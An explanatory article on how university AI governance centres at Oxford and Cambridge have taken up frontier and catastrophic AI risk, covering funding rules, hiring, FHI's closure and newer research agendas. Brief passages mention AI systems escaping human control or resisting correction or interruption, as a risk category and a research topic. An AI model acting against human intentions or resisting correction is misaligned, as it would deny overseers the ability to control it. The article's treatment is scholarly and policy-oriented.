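# Frontier-Risk Programmes at University AI Governance Centres

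## University AI governance centres before and after 2023

University AI governance centres are research units that study how governments, companies and international bodies can steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Their staff come from law, political science, philosophy, economics and computer science, and they write for officials, companies and academic journals. Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, MIT, Georgetown, Berkeley and Harvard each have at least one. Before 2023, only a few such units, mostly British, worked mainly on the possibility that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. Since then, some of the others have added that work, some have recast it in their own terms, and some have largely avoided it. A centre's approach to these risks depends partly on what its researchers believe about AI, but also on who employs them, for how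 long, and who funds them.

### How a centre hires and pays people

A centre's staff are usually employed by the university, and a host unit (the faculty, school or department the centre belongs to) usually controls hiring and accounts. Some centres report to the central administration instead. Stanford's policy *Establishing and Managing Independent Laboratories, Institutes and Centers* (1982, last revised in 2007) covers centres that involve faculty from more than one school. Such a centre must have a tenured professor as director, and it admits no students and confers no degrees. It typically has no faculty posts outside the regular departments, though the Provost can approve exceptions and designated policy centres may receive authority to appoint fellows.

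Berkeley's parent university takes a similar approach. Under the University of California's *Organized Research Units*, a research unit exists to support work "complementary to the academic goals" of departments. Units that span several campuses face tighter rules. They cannot make any faculty appointments, and they close after five years unless they request and pass a review. The prospect of outside money cannot be the only reason for starting one or keeping it open.

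A director who wants to hire a professor generally needs a department to agree. The University of Kentucky's *Recommendations of the Senate Council Ad Hoc Committee on Multidisciplinary Centers* (2012) says that faculty could not hold their primary appointment in a multidisciplinary centre, so directors had to ask departments to grant one. The example is old and comes from a different kind of university, but it shows where a hire can fail. A department wants someone who can teach its courses and publish in its journals, and a specialist in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities may do neither. Outside faculty can also influence appointments to research posts. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that they sat on the Oxford institute's appointment panels and that this narrowed some early hires. A host can also stop recruitment altogether, as Oxford's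 Faculty of Philosophy did to the same institute from 2020, according to the institute's closing statement.

Tenure is the American term for a permanent appointment that a university can end only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. Most researchers at a centre have no comparable security. Boston University's *Research Faculty* describes the usual alternative, in which outside grants pay the salary, teaching is optional, and the appointment runs for a stated term with no expectation of renewal. British universities no longer grant tenure in the American sense, and the nearest equivalent is an open-ended contract. Fitzmaurice (2026), in *HEC Discussion Paper*, written for a union audience, counts 71,715 fixed-term academics in the UK in 2023/24, about 29 per cent of the total of 246,930 given in Times Higher Education's *Number of academics working in the UK falls for first time*.

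The fixed-term share among research-only staff is almost certainly much higher. Fitzmaurice puts 30,860 of the fixed-term staff in teaching-only posts, which leaves about 40,900 in posts that involve research. Times Higher Education's *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce* gives research-only posts as 21 per cent of the total a year later, or roughly 51,000 people. Unless many of those 40,900 also teach, most research-only academics are on fixed-term contracts. A researcher with eighteen months left has to think about what the next funder or appointment panel will want. A tenured professor can work on a question that nobody will fund, but she has usually built her reputation on other questions.

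These fixed terms depend on soft money, meaning time-limited grant income rather than a university's permanent budget. Stanford asks anyone proposing an independent centre for a three-to-five-year schedule of income and spending, and a fallback plan in case the hoped-for gifts or grants do not arrive.

A grant covers direct costs, such as the salaries of the people on the project, and usually contributes to indirect costs, or overheads, such as buildings, payroll, lawyers and the accounts office. Funders differ widely on overheads. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy and a major source of money for work on catastrophic AI risk, limits universities to 10 per cent of direct costs. In the worked example in its *Policy on Indirect Costs*, a university with $100 of direct costs may add $10 of overhead and ask for $110. A request for $100 that includes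 $10 of overhead breaks the rule, because $10 is about 11 per cent of the $90 in direct costs. The funder's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the university cap as non-negotiable and put the typical limit for other organisations at 15 per cent, so an independent think tank can get slightly better terms than a university.

British figures give some idea of what the host university pays. Universities there calculate the "full economic cost" of their work, which the Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026) defines as total expenditure plus a margin for long-term sustainability. King's College London's *University costing data must be better used to tackle financial crisis* reports that universities recover an average of 68 per cent of that cost on research council grants, although the funding model assumes 80 per cent, and 56 per cent on charity-funded research. At the average charity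 rate, a university must find £44,000 elsewhere for a project with a full cost of £100,000. Fees from overseas students have filled much of the gap, and the King's researchers warn that universities will be less willing to subsidise research if those fees fall. The shortfall on research was almost £5.49 billion in 2024-25, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities’ research costs shortfall rises again*.

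These averages include laboratories and expensive equipment, so they probably overstate the cost of hosting a dozen people who mainly need laptops. Still, a large philanthropic grant to a centre can leave its host university with extra costs. A dean may therefore slow down a grant for catastrophic-risk research for financial reasons, without having any view on catastrophic risk.

### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and research agendas

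Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes with each major release. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) also included danger in the definition. They limited the term to highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They wrote "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They excluded narrow systems, such as a model built to optimise the toxicity of compounds, because more targeted law suits those better, and they conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulators to use without refinement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Frontier AI Governance* uses the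 simpler definition, the most advanced general-purpose systems, and treats these systems separately because their capabilities are often unprecedented, which makes the risks hard to assess.

Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, whether from people misusing a system or from the system's own actions. Existential risk, the older term at Oxford and Cambridge, covers only human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but probably not existential.

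A research agenda is a published list of questions that its authors think a field should answer, usually with reasons for their order. Publishing one takes little effort and doesn't commit a centre to doing the work, so the centre's hires and papers are better evidence of its priorities.

### The field before 2023

Two British institutes had focused mainly on extreme risks: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, founded in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which started in 2012. The larger American centres mostly studied existing harms, such as biased automated decisions, the loss of privacy and the power of online platforms, or AI's role in national security. The division was never complete. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, compiled a reading list on catastrophic risk at Harvard's Berkman Center in 2015, and CISAC, a security centre at Stanford,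 hosted a talk, announced as *Governing the AI Revolution*, by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale and a research associate of the Oxford institute.

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) is Dafoe's fullest statement of the subject and the best baseline for judging what came later. Dafoe defined the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems. He sorted its questions into three clusters, which he compared to the problems of building a city.

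On the technical landscape, Dafoe asked which capabilities might appear, in what order, and whether they would come gradually or suddenly. He also asked how progress depends on inputs such as computing power, talent and data, and how much it would cost to make systems safe. Another of his questions, which is still relevant, was whether outsiders could observe that a system is safe, as external oversight or an agreement between states would require.

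AI politics corresponds to the developers, residents and businesses who want different things from the city. Dafoe asked whether surveillance and automated persuasion would make totalitarian governments more durable, how countries would respond to mass unemployment, and under what circumstances a state would take control of AI research or close it off. He suggested that international security might matter most. He worried about a race in which firms or countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead, and listed possible ways out, including common standards, verification, enforcement and international control.

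The third cluster, ideal governance, covers the values that global institutions ought to serve and the mechanisms that could persuade powerful actors to accept them.

The agenda names four sources of catastrophe: totalitarianism made robust by AI, war between great powers, superhuman systems that do not share human values, and a slow erosion of values as everyone adapts to competition. Dafoe said he concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for people who already gave priority to extreme stakes, many of them in the effective altruism community (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). He added that this focus did not imply such risks were probable. He also declined to rank the questions for the field as a whole, so the 2018 document is a good guide to the subject's range but not to its priorities.

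He advised individual researchers to prefer questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and wrote that a question was more likely to be neglected if it fell outside the focus of traditional research communities. This advice fits poorly with how universities hire, because the members of appointment panels come from those communities. A young academic who followed it would be choosing the topics that a department was least equipped to judge.

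### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a few months legislators with no previous interest in machine learning were holding hearings about it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The subject became much harder to dismiss as a niche interest of a few philosophers, although many academics still thought the statement wrong or self-serving.

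*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July and put the concern in terms that civil servants could use. Anderljung and colleagues identified three problems. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what it has built. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use. Models can also spread quickly, which lets people get around the developer's safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers are doing, and mechanisms to secure compliance, possibly including licences. The models then in use did not yet appear to them to have capabilities that met their definition, but they argued that regulators should assume the next generation might.

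Most of this work came from outside universities. Of the 24 authors, eight listed a university, such as Cambridge or Harvard, and eight listed an AI company or its research arm (Gillian Hadfield of Toronto listed both). Only one of the six lead authors, the economist Anton Korinek, listed a university. The paper includes a note that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Even so, the academic centres that later took up frontier AI adopted terms that companies and independent institutes had done much to shape.

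The paper also covers far less than Dafoe's agenda. It mostly leaves out great-power war, totalitarianism and the question of what an ideal world order would look like, and focuses instead on regulating a handful of developers. Anderljung and colleagues presented their proposal as one part of a wider policy portfolio, but the narrower problem suited governments, which needed something to regulate, and was easier to divide into separate research papers.

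By the autumn the term had entered official use. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists the documents that regulators and researchers were working from, including the British government's "Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety" and US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also cites an article on regulating the AI frontier that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published on 26 October 2023, six days before Britain's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. At the summit 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain also announced its AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

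In 2023, AI models became more capable, governments asked university centres for advice, and academics in other departments became aware of AI governance as a subject. Because these changes happened at about the same time, the date on which a centre changed course is weak evidence of why it did so. The topics it took up are better evidence. A centre that follows demand should study much the same topics as funders and ministries ask for, whereas one that follows the evidence about risk should take up some questions that none of them has asked.

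### Eight questions for comparing the centres

A centre can take up a question, reframe it to fit its own discipline, or leave it alone. Leaving a question alone needs careful interpretation, since a small law faculty, for example, has good reasons not to test models for biological weapons knowledge. The table lists eight recurring questions in frontier AI policy, with their place in the 2018 agenda and the 2023 paper.

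| Question | What it asks | Treatment in 2018 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | How can testers find out what a model is able to do, especially if it is dangerous? | Dafoe has a section on measuring capabilities; Anderljung and colleagues make evaluations the basis of risk assessment |
| Risk thresholds | How much risk is too much to train or release a model? | No heading in Dafoe; Anderljung and colleagues tie release to assessed risk but leave open where the line falls |
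| Compute governance | Can governments use the chips and computing power behind large models to monitor or restrict them? | In Dafoe's overview, compute is an input for forecasting; in 2023 it is also a first test of which models to regulate |
| Verification of international agreements | How could one state check that another is keeping its promises about AI? | A prominent topic in Dafoe; the 2023 building blocks concern reporting to regulators |
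| Liability | Who pays when a model causes harm? | No heading in Dafoe, and not one of the three building blocks of 2023 |
| Company safety practices | What should developers do without waiting for a law, and can anyone rely on it? | Dafoe asks what advice to give AI laboratories; Anderljung and colleagues call self-regulation a first step and expect it to fall short |
| Open model weights | Should developers publish the learned numerical values that let anyone run and alter a model? | No heading in Dafoe; part of the proliferation problem in 2023 |
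| Loss of control | Could a system act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct? | One of Dafoe's four sources of catastrophe; in 2023, an example of a dangerous capability |

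## Oxford: from the Future of Humanity Institute to the AI Governance Initiative

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley summit had made the institute's main concern a subject for ministers. Oxford continued to work on that subject through a second unit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose director was attending AI summits by May 2024. The Initiative has since received a large grant from the philanthropic funder that had been the institute's most important backer. Several people have worked with both, but the two units belong to different parts of the university and study quite different questions.

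### The institute and the philosophy faculty

Sandberg, who joined the institute in January 2006, wrote the fullest account of its history and closure. He calls it an oral history and warns that it is biased and incomplete.

The institute started as a three-year project funded by James Martin, an IT entrepreneur whose gifts also paid for what is now the Oxford Martin School. It had three salaried researchers besides its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sandberg writes that they felt strongly constrained to produce papers that were "academically legible", or recognisable to other academics as scholarship, and that they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. A European Union project paid for work on the ethics of human enhancement, and from 2013 the reinsurer Amlin paid £0.9m for research on systemic risk in insurance. The researchers produced 40 journal papers in about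 20 months. But for several years, pressure from funders and faculty kept existential risk from AI, which already worried them as much as anything did, from becoming a core part of their academic work.

Money was no longer the problem after 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestselling book on the dangers of advanced AI. The European Research Council awarded €2m. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018, and the donation behind the second grant was the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. At its peak the institute had around 40 staff, and researchers could set up their own teams with little interference. A large part of the £13.3m remained unspent, which Sandberg blames on the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and, later, its hiring freezes. This case challenges the view that funders decide what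 a centre studies, because a sympathetic funder gave generous, unrestricted money and the institute could not use much of it.

Smaller sums caused trouble too. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, the institute's staff had to read and write 308 emails to get it released into their account. One administrator jokingly named a unit of 308 emails "the Oxford". The number is hard to interpret because nobody has published a count for a comparable grant elsewhere in the university, and the institute's staff wrote some of the emails themselves.

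*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a reported history by the journalist Tom Ough from November 2024, gives an example with clearer consequences. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, had led a Covid-19 forecasting project during the first wave and wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, part of which would have gone on hiring outside software engineers. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, and the extension never happened.

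Senior appointments were harder still and, according to Sandberg, nearly impossible to arrange for someone from outside philosophy. By the end, most of the research team were not philosophers, so the institute could evidently recruit junior researchers from other fields on short contracts, but it struggled to bring in established academics to lead them. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist behind the 2018 research agenda, did join in 2017 and built the Governance of AI Program into the institute's largest team.

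That team left in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent organisation. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's administrative restrictions. Oxford lost the group whose work was closest to what governments would ask for two years later. Markus Anderljung, who had published with Dafoe's team at Oxford, was first author on *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023.

The faculty's 2020 hiring freeze also covered fundraising. Ough reports that the freeze was occasionally relaxed through negotiation, but by June 2022 headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer.

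### What Oxford said, and the trouble around Bostrom

Oxford has never given a detailed public reason for closing the Future of Humanity Institute. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided as a result to close the institute. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, carried a university statement that called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. Ough sent the university a detailed list of questions and received the same statement as the Oxford Times. Several former staff told him that relations had worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018, and the chair declined to be interviewed. The closest thing to an official reason comes second-hand from Bostrom, who said the university had told him it lacked the operational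 capacity to manage the institute.

The faculty's side therefore has to come from other people, including some of the institute's friends. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there who became the founding executive director of Cambridge's existential risk centre, wrote that the institute constantly did itself serious harm by being uncooperative. His criticism deserves more weight than most because he had run a similar centre at a similar university. Ough listed some of the things that irritated the faculty. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, which left the faculty with the monthly bill. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter telling Bostrom that he delegated badly and had put his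 own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received.

Sandberg concedes much of this. He writes that the institute invested too little in university politics, several times badly misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew.

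These accounts are compatible. A philosophy faculty judges people by peer-reviewed papers in good journals and appoints them to teach subjects that change slowly. The Future of Humanity Institute had become larger than the faculty that housed it, employed mostly non-philosophers, and thought that delay in its work could cost lives. It also made little effort to be liked. These differences can explain the result even if the faculty was not hostile to the study of catastrophe, and there is some evidence that it was not. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on big questions about the long-term future but in a more conventional academic style, was still operating in the same faculty when Ough wrote.

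Controversies over Bostrom and his allies made matters worse. In January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive of an old mailing list, he published an email he had sent to the list in 1996, aged 23. In it he asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom repudiated the email and apologised without reservation, but wrote that he would leave it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability. Some of his own staff disapproved of the apology. A spokesperson quoted in Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* condemned his views in the email, and the Faculty Board rejected the views and the language. The university suspended him and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted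 his apology as sincere.

The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business had embarrassed the institute a few months earlier, because he was a leading donor to effective altruism and some of the institute's staff had been travelling to the Bahamas to help plan his philanthropy. Émile Torres, a philosopher and long-standing critic, described the ideas associated with the institute as "eugenics on steroids".

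None of this can have caused the freeze of 2020 or the departure of the governance team in 2021. Bostrom told Ough that he had asked the university whether the email influenced the closure, and that it said no. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday* claimed to have been consulted in a review of the institute's position before the email came out, and said the institute's relationship with the university was already highly dysfunctional. But the suspension probably did hurt the institute's chances of rescue. Staff had discussed bringing in a chief executive, joining a college, leaving the university or transferring to the physics department. The university had forbidden the director to contact his colleagues, and for seven months of 2023 it refused to discuss the institute's future with them because, it said, that was a matter for him.

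### The AI Governance Initiative and its host

The Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary body that spans Oxford's faculties and colleges, hosts the AI Governance Initiative. The School also supplied about 60 per cent of the Future of Humanity Institute's funding between 2005 and 2016. Sandberg recalls that the School pushed its researchers to answer the "so what?" question by explaining how a finding could change anything.

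According to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *About*, the initiative's co-directors are Robert Trager, a social scientist who specialises in international relations and frontier AI regulation, and Maike Osborne, who specialises in machine learning. Osborne was connected to the old institute through a programme on future technology, where Osborne and the economist Carl Frey produced the much-quoted estimate that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk of automation. Fazl Barez, whom the Oxford Martin School lists as technical director, supervises students and postdoctoral researchers in model safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

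Others have come from the institute and its offshoot. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, while at the institute and is now a senior researcher at the initiative. Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, returned in 2024 as a visiting fellow of the School. Ben Bucknall was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI before he started a doctorate in Oxford's engineering department, according to MATS's *Benjamin Bucknall*.

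By the end of 2024, the initiative had five research areas: the regulation of frontier AI, governance between states, AI governance in China, the effects of new technologies on society, and technical AI governance (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter*, 2024). A year later, it had newer lines of work. Marta Ziosi, who had been a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, was building a team on risk management and technical standards. Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher, had begun studying how to design institutions for AI governance. Andrew Sutton, a former banker, led work on how AI might cause parts of the financial system to fail and how investors could reduce AI risks. The initiative also ran a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and has since advertised AI training for social scientists.

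The AI Governance Initiative focuses more on policy than the Future of Humanity Institute did. Its affiliates have worked at the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Trager gave nearly 100 talks in 2024. This closeness to government gives researchers good information about what officials need, but it also makes researchers likely to study whatever officials happen to be drafting.

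### The 2025 grant and the doctoral programme

In March 2025 the initiative received a four-year grant of £4,251,555 to create a technical AI governance programme, according to *University of Oxford* (2025) by Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. The grant, about £1.06m a year, supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty who want to do technical analysis useful for governing AI. If the funder's usual 10 per cent limit applies, the university can put no more than about £97,000 a year towards overheads.

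The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) introduces seven doctoral students who started in autumn 2025 and two postdoctoral researchers. One of the postdoctoral researchers wrote a thesis on random graphs that change over time, and the other wrote one on cause and effect in quantum networks. Hiring a probability theorist for a governance centre is a bet that mathematical ability is scarcer than knowledge of policy, and that people can learn policy on the job.

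The students belong to the Department of Engineering Science or the Department of Computer Science. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's call for applicants, each has a technical supervisor from one of those departments and a second supervisor in governance, policy or law. The Future of Humanity Institute had also funded doctoral students, from 2018, in subjects as different as law and zoology, but the new programme has a defined subject and a department that helps to host it. Its graduates will have degrees in engineering or computer science, which appointment panels in those fields can assess even if they have no opinion on AI governance.

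The grant may not cover seven students a year, the number the initiative said in 2024 that it expected to fund. If places lasted four years, like the joint studentship that AIMS CDT, an Oxford training centre for research on autonomous machines, advertised in *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship*, there would be 28 students by the fourth year. Dividing the grant's yearly average among them gives about £38,000 each for fees and living costs, and leaves nothing for postdoctoral researchers, whose pay starts at £49,119 in a 2026 advertisement carried by TSG Lab, an Oxford research group. Either the cohorts will shrink or other money will have to make up the difference. Some of it may come from the departments, which considered applicants for funding of their own if they applied by early December 2025.

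### Three agendas

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, is in effect the programme's founding document. In *How to Apply?*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative encourages prospective students to read it before drafting a proposal. Technical AI governance means technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. The case for it is that policymakers often want things that nobody yet knows how to do, and lack the information to judge which of their options would work. According to the Initiative's *Technical AI Governance*, technical researchers can identify where intervention is necessary, assess whether a proposed measure would be effective, and build the mechanisms that make compliance or enforcement possible.

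A government that wants companies to report very large training runs needs to know whether the size of a run is a good guide to danger, and whether a given reporting threshold would catch the models that matter. Cloud companies also need to be able to tell a training run from the other work their customers do on rented chips, preferably without reading their data. Researchers at the initiative have worked on this task, called workload classification, and on how much access outside evaluators need to a model.

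Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues offer a taxonomy and an initial catalogue of unsolved problems for technical researchers and funders. The catalogue suits graduate students, who need problems they can finish, but it can make governance look more technical than it is. Better workload classification would do little for a government that does not want to regulate, and solving the most tractable problems would not necessarily reduce risk the most.

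*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), led by Ben Harack, a doctoral affiliate of the initiative, starts from the premise that the political feasibility of an agreement between states can depend on whether each can determine that the others are complying. The reasoning is familiar from arms control. A country that limits its AI development gives up an advantage, and if it cannot see what its rivals are doing, it has to assume that they may be cheating. Better verification could therefore make states willing to accept some agreements they would now reject.

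According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary, Harack and colleagues examine how states could verify each of several possible agreements. Treating them separately is sensible because they require such different evidence. Verifying a cap on the computing power used for training would require information about chips and data centres, whereas verifying a promise not to use AI for some military purpose would require information about what a finished system does, which is much easier to hide. An inspection method that revealed how a rival's model works would also spread the capabilities that the agreement was supposed to contain. A state might well refuse inspection for that reason even if it intended to comply. Doctoral students can accordingly study privacy-preserving transparency, which the University of Oxford lists as a research problem alongside compute oversight, model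 evaluation and standards.

The third agenda is about companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that most AI-specific risk management standards predate frontier models and assume a system with one narrow use. It covers five stages of risk management (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation) and sorts the open problems at each stage into three types: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, emerging practices at AI companies that conflict with or even undermine established risk management, and agreed practices that are poorly implemented.

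This sorting is useful because the three kinds of problem call for different responses. More research is appropriate if nobody knows how to estimate the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon, but it won't help if a company knows how to run a test and skips it. Ziosi and colleagues also name the people best placed to deal with each problem, such as developers, regulators or outside evaluators, but deliberately propose no solutions. The paper has 29 authors from many organisations, who probably could not have agreed on more than what is unsolved.

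### What changed with the host

The table compares the work that Sandberg describes with the initiative's published work.

| Subject | Future of Humanity Institute | AI Governance Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between AI developers | A formal model of how winner-takes-all races favour haste over caution | Standards and reporting rules that could apply to all developers |
| International control | Lessons from the failed Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons | Methods of verifying particular agreements on AI |
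| Technical safety | Theories of how to make an AI system accept correction or interruption | Evaluations, interpretability, and whether a model's written reasoning explains its answers |
| Economic effects | Automation of jobs | Finance, and unequal access to AI agents |
| Biological risk | A dedicated team | No research area |
| Moral status of digital minds | A programme in its last years | No research area |
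| The long-term future of humanity | The founding subject | No research area |

Of the eight questions in the previous section's table, the initiative has worked on model evaluations, risk thresholds, compute governance, verification and company safety practices. Its two newsletters list no outputs on liability or open model weights, although Bostrom had published a paper on openness in AI development in 2017. The initiative treats loss of control mainly as a measurement problem. In an article listed by the Oxford Martin School, Osborne and Barez argue that existing instruments cannot determine whether AI is slipping out of human control, and that better ones are a realistic way to restrain both the technology and the companies that own it.

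The move from a philosophy faculty to a policy-minded school doesn't explain very well why the agenda shifted from digital minds and the far future to audits and standards. Dafoe's team was already studying AI races, international control and China's AI capabilities inside the philosophy faculty, so much of the shift towards governance came before the change of host. The Martin School also funded the old institute's most speculative years, when the school wanted it to look for long-term, overarching issues while the school's other units dealt with more specific topics.

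The terms of the funding explain more. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave Bostrom's institute money that he could spend on nearly anything, whereas its 2025 grant to the initiative was for a technical AI governance programme, which the initiative is now building. Government demand and timing also favoured technical work, since a programme could hardly have studied evaluations of frontier models in 2010. Demand explains the work on verification less well, because no treaty yet required states to check one another's AI development. But verification had been prominent in Dafoe's 2018 agenda, which he wrote for much the same community that now funds the initiative.

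The new host changed who could lead the work and where students could belong. A professor of machine learning co-directs the initiative, and an engineering department helps to host its technical programme, whereas making senior appointments from outside philosophy had been one of the old institute's worst difficulties. The change also left some questions without an institutional home. In its closing statement, quoted in BioEdge's *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, the institute said that AI companies, government agencies and specialised academic centres now pursue topics that once survived at the margins of one philosophy department. That is plainly true of AI risk, but less obviously true of the stranger subjects, which no ministry needs and few engineering supervisors would take on.

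Job security has hardly improved. Bostrom's institute hired people on two- or three-year contracts, partly because dismissal at Oxford is so difficult, and offered extensions to perhaps 30 per cent of them. The initiative's 2026 advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher in AI and risk also offers a two-year fixed term. If the grant's four years run from the award date, the funding ends in March 2029, about six months before a student who began a four-year doctorate in October 2025 is due to finish.

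## Cambridge: existential risk research inside a teaching institute

Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity on 21 November 2023, at about the time Oxford's philosophy faculty announced that it would not renew the last contracts at the Future of Humanity Institute. The Cambridge institute combines the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) and the newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI. It belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities and teaches postgraduates as well as doing research.

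### Three centres in one institute

The astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price started CSER in 2012. It had famous supporters, but according to CSER's *About us*, its first postdoctoral researchers didn't arrive until September 2015. Private sponsors paid for workshops and grant-writing. CSER's bid for European Research Council funding reached the final round but failed. CSER works on biological risks, environmental risks, AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general.

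CFI had an easier start, opening in 2016 with £10m over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. It had begun teaching well before the merger. According to the University of Cambridge's launch announcement, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, CFI's master's course in AI ethics was entering its fourth year and a second course had just opened. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI builds AI systems, such as software that lets people with severe disabilities type with their eyes. The student newspaper Varsity reported an agreement that would make Google the centre's first funding partner.

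The merger was fairly loose. The Institute for Technology and Humanity called itself an "umbrella structure" under which the centres would continue their own work. CSER's previous host was probably another humanities unit, since CRASSH's *Haydn Belfield* lists CSER's administrator among the staff of Cambridge's humanities research centre in 2017 and 2018. The institute now spends about £6m a year, according to the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026), and its manager reports to the School. The manager's job is permanent, unlike the CSER posts described below.

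CSER gained colleagues who knew how to run a degree course and others who knew how to build AI. CFI gained less at first, because it already had courses and a long grant, but that grant was due to run out in 2026, and being part of a shared institute makes that less alarming. Any losses are harder to identify. Both centres kept their names and subjects, though existential risk became one concern among several at an institute that also studies wellbeing and product design.

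The merger did not give CSER secure leadership. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) describes a $1m grant to CSER and says the funder's support had paid for a five-year director's post. The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and Tallinn co-founded it too. The historian Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023 and left for Columbia University about a year and a half later. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* then offered a one-year post, which might become permanent "conditional on the success" of a new master's course. The advert gives no reason for the shorter term. It asked the new director to help "secure longevity for the Centre within the University", which suggests that the centre's future there was not secure.

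### AI: Futures and Responsibility

CSER and CFI jointly run AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme on the long-term effects of AI. In one strand, researchers study how developments in AI might affect society in extreme or long-lasting ways. In another, they develop interventions to reduce the risks, and in the third, they work with governments and companies to put recommendations into practice.

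These are stages of work rather than topics, so the programme could take up nearly any question in AI governance. Its main constraint is a preference for measures that are likely to help across many possible futures, because nobody knows how AI will develop. By this standard, giving governments better information about who is building the largest systems is a better policy than one that only makes sense if AI systems start pursuing their own goals, since the information is useful whether the danger turns out to be accident, misuse or a race between states.

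### The case for governing chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make a roughly similar case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known frontier-risk report with Cambridge authors. They argue that governments can regulate AI through compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run it. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* describes the report as co-led by CFI, CSER and Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy, together with OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. This slightly overstates Cambridge's role, since four of the 19 authors worked there, against five at OpenAI, and Haydn Belfield, the former CSER administrator, was the only Cambridge researcher among the eight primary authors.

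The argument has two parts. First, compute matters because models generally become more capable when developers train them with more of it, and the amount used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months. Second, compute is easier to control than the other technical ingredients of AI because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues point to four properties that make compute easier to control.

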